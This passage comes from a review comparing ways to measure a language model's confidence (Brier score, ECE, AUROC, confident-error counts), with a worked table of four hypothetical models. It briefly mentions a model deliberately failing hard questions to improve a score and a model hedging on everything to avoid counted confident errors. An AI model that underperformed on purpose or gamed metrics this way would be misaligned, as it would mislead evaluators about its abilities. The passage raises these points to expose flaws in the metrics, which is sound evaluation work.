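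Chidambaram and Ge recommend choosing a proper score first and reporting its calibration term. For the Brier score, that term uses squared gaps. They prove that no proper score has a calibration term that uses the absolute gaps in ECE. Ferrer and Ramos would instead leave the calibration term out once development is over.

Critics of proper scores object that one number mixes a model's accuracy with how well its confidence matches that accuracy. This matters whenever researchers rank models by the Brier score of their stated confidence, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues do. In an extreme case from Chidambaram and Ge, a classifier with 1,000 categories always picks a wrong one and gives it a confidence barely above 0.001. The Brier score of that confidence is about 0.000001, which is nearly perfect. Chidambaram and Ge would score the probabilities of all the categories instead, but this doesn't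 work for open-ended questions, which have no list of possible answers.

Dividing the Brier score by its uncertainty term solves part of the problem. In the earlier example where training improved accuracy, calibration and ranking but made the Brier score worse, the divided score correctly falls, from 1.00 to 0.92. But the divided score also improves when a model fails on purpose, falling from 0.75 to 0.38 in the example where the model gives up on 40 hard questions, so accuracy has to be reported with it.

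### Ranking by AUROC

Manokhin (2026) argues in *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* that discrimination is harder to fix than calibration, because a developer can correct confidence levels afterwards with an adjustment that keeps their order, but no such adjustment can improve the order. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC for a related reason. Stated confidence is often on the wrong scale, and agreement among a few samples can take only a few values, but both may still put answers in a useful order.

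Manokhin's evidence comes from 21 classifiers on 30 tabular datasets. XGBoost was badly calibrated, and Venn-Abers recalibration lowered its log loss by an average of 12.6% with almost no effect on AUROC. CatBoost was already fairly well calibrated, and the same method raised its log loss by 2.1%. So recalibration can often fix poor calibration, but it also adds some noise.

When a model's confidence only weakly separates its right answers from its wrong ones, reducing errors can mean withholding many right answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. That share is still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and it falls below 5% only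 at 0.95 or higher. They found that published AUROCs for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85, and suspect that models may lack the information to do much better. The Qwen3-14B probe's AUROC of 0.913 on EntityQuestions suggests that models can do better than that, at least on questions like those used to fit the probe.

AUROC alone doesn't determine how many answers a model can supply at a given error rate. Suppose two models each get 300 answers right and 100 wrong. The first gives high confidence to 126 of its right answers and low confidence to the rest. The second gives low confidence to 42 of its wrong answers and high confidence to the rest. Both have an AUROC of 0.71. The first can supply 126 answers with no errors. The second has 58 errors among its 358 high-confidence answers, and its confidence doesn't distinguish them from the right ones, so it can't get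 its error rate below 16%.

Fixing calibration later also requires labelled answers that resemble the ones in use. Moon's recalibration, for example, failed when applied to a set with more obscure questions. Ferrer and Ramos report that calibration seems more sensitive than ranking to a change in the data. This supports both sides, since ranking may be the more stable property of a model, but a correction fitted on one dataset may not work on another.

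Often nobody applies a correction. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because people and other programs see only the text the model writes. A reader who sees 99% when the correct figure is 70% is misled, even if a developer could have corrected the number. Supporters of AUROC can reply that many systems use the number only to choose which answers to check and never show it to anyone.

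Some researchers combine ranking and calibration into one score. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) selects models by 0.6 × AUROC + 0.4 × (1 − ECE), because ranking matters slightly more but a badly miscalibrated score isn't usable as a probability. Under this formula, a gain of 0.10 in AUROC makes up for a rise of 0.15 in ECE. Nothing in either measure justifies that weighting, and Flores and colleagues argue that the two can't be meaningfully combined, whereas the parts of a proper score are already in the same units. How to weigh the two matters in practice because *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) found a persistent trade-off between ranking and calibration among the methods it tested.

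### Counting confident errors

People are less likely to check an answer that sounds certain, so confident errors can do the most damage. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of invented court decisions that models have cited with complete confidence. OpenAI researchers say that overconfident, plausible falsehoods make models less useful and less trusted. An average over all answers can hide such errors. A count of confident errors shows how many there are, and if the harm per error is known, multiplying the two gives the total harm.

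Yona and colleagues would redefine hallucination as a confident error, so that a wrong answer with a suitable warning no longer counts. Their model with an AUROC of 0.71 could then keep all its right answers, instead of withholding half of them, and mark the answers it doubts. They want each warning to reflect the model's own uncertainty, so "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again.

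A model whose warnings match its own uncertainty can still be confidently wrong, by making the same mistake every time. Yona and colleagues call these honest mistakes and say that only more knowledge will remove them. More knowledge may not be enough, however. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that models can give wrong answers with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge. A count of confident errors includes these cases, but a test of whether warnings match the model's uncertainty could miss them.

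A serious weakness of the count is that its threshold is arbitrary, and the choice of threshold can determine whether confident errors appear to have fallen or risen. A developer can address this by setting the threshold in advance, based on how much harm an error would do, or by using CSR, which needs no threshold but whose value can depend on a single answer.

Small samples are a harder problem because only more data can fix them. Supporting a claim that confident errors are rare requires hundreds of confident answers.

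The count is also easy to game, because a model can avoid confident errors by never sounding sure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a model that hedges on everything gives no useful signal, as do Yona and colleagues. Publishing the number of right answers above the same threshold would expose such hedging.

### What divides the views

In the next example, a different model scores best on each measure. Every model answers the same 1,000 questions. "Divided Brier score" means the Brier score divided by the uncertainty term. The last two rows give a user's average loss at two thresholds.

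| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidences | 500 at 0.96 (480 right), 500 at 0.44 (220 right) | 1,000 at 0.97 (900 right) | 650 at 0.99 (640 right), 350 at 0.80 (60 right) | 1,000 at 0.60 (700 right) |
| ECE | 0 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.142 | 0.095 | 0.198 | 0.220 |
| AUROC | 0.810 | 0.5 | 0.940 | 0.5 |
| Errors at 0.95 or above | 20 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
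| Divided Brier score | 0.68 | 1.05 | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| Brier score after recalibration | 0.142 | 0.090 | 0.060 | 0.210 |
| Loss at threshold 0.5 | 0.120 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Loss at threshold 0.95 | 0.030 | 0.095 | 0.013 | 0.035 |

People disagree partly about whether accuracy should count. Someone choosing an assistant has good reason to prefer B, which gets 900 questions right while the others get 700, and this accuracy improves its Brier score. But B's confidence doesn't help identify which of its answers are wrong. For a claim about self-assessment, the divided score is fairer, and it ranks A first and B slightly behind a model that always states its own accuracy.

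The argument for AUROC also assumes that a developer can recalibrate the model with a correction that still works in use. With such a correction, C moves from third place on the Brier score to first. The argument for ECE assumes that users take the raw numbers as they are, which would make C a dangerous choice because it gives a confidence of 0.80 for 350 answers, of which only 17% are right.

The choice of measure also depends on where the decision thresholds lie. B is best at 0.5 and C at 0.95, while D, which makes no confident errors, is best at neither. Flores and colleagues recommend AUROC when someone can act on only a limited number of cases and that number varies, the loss at one threshold when it is known, and a proper score when it isn't. They recommend a Brier score restricted to a plausible range of thresholds when users can name one. To compute it, they move every confidence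 outside the range to the nearer end, take the Brier score, subtract the score that the true labels would get after the same change, and divide the result by the width of the range.

They tried this on models that predict breast cancer, for which guidelines variously recommend offering preventive treatment at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. One model, tuned for a threshold of 2%, had the worst ordinary Brier score of the four they compared, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others. When the score covered only thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, the same model had the best score, 0.000545 against 0.000662. Doctors who follow any of those guidelines would therefore probably do best with the model that the ordinary score ranks last.
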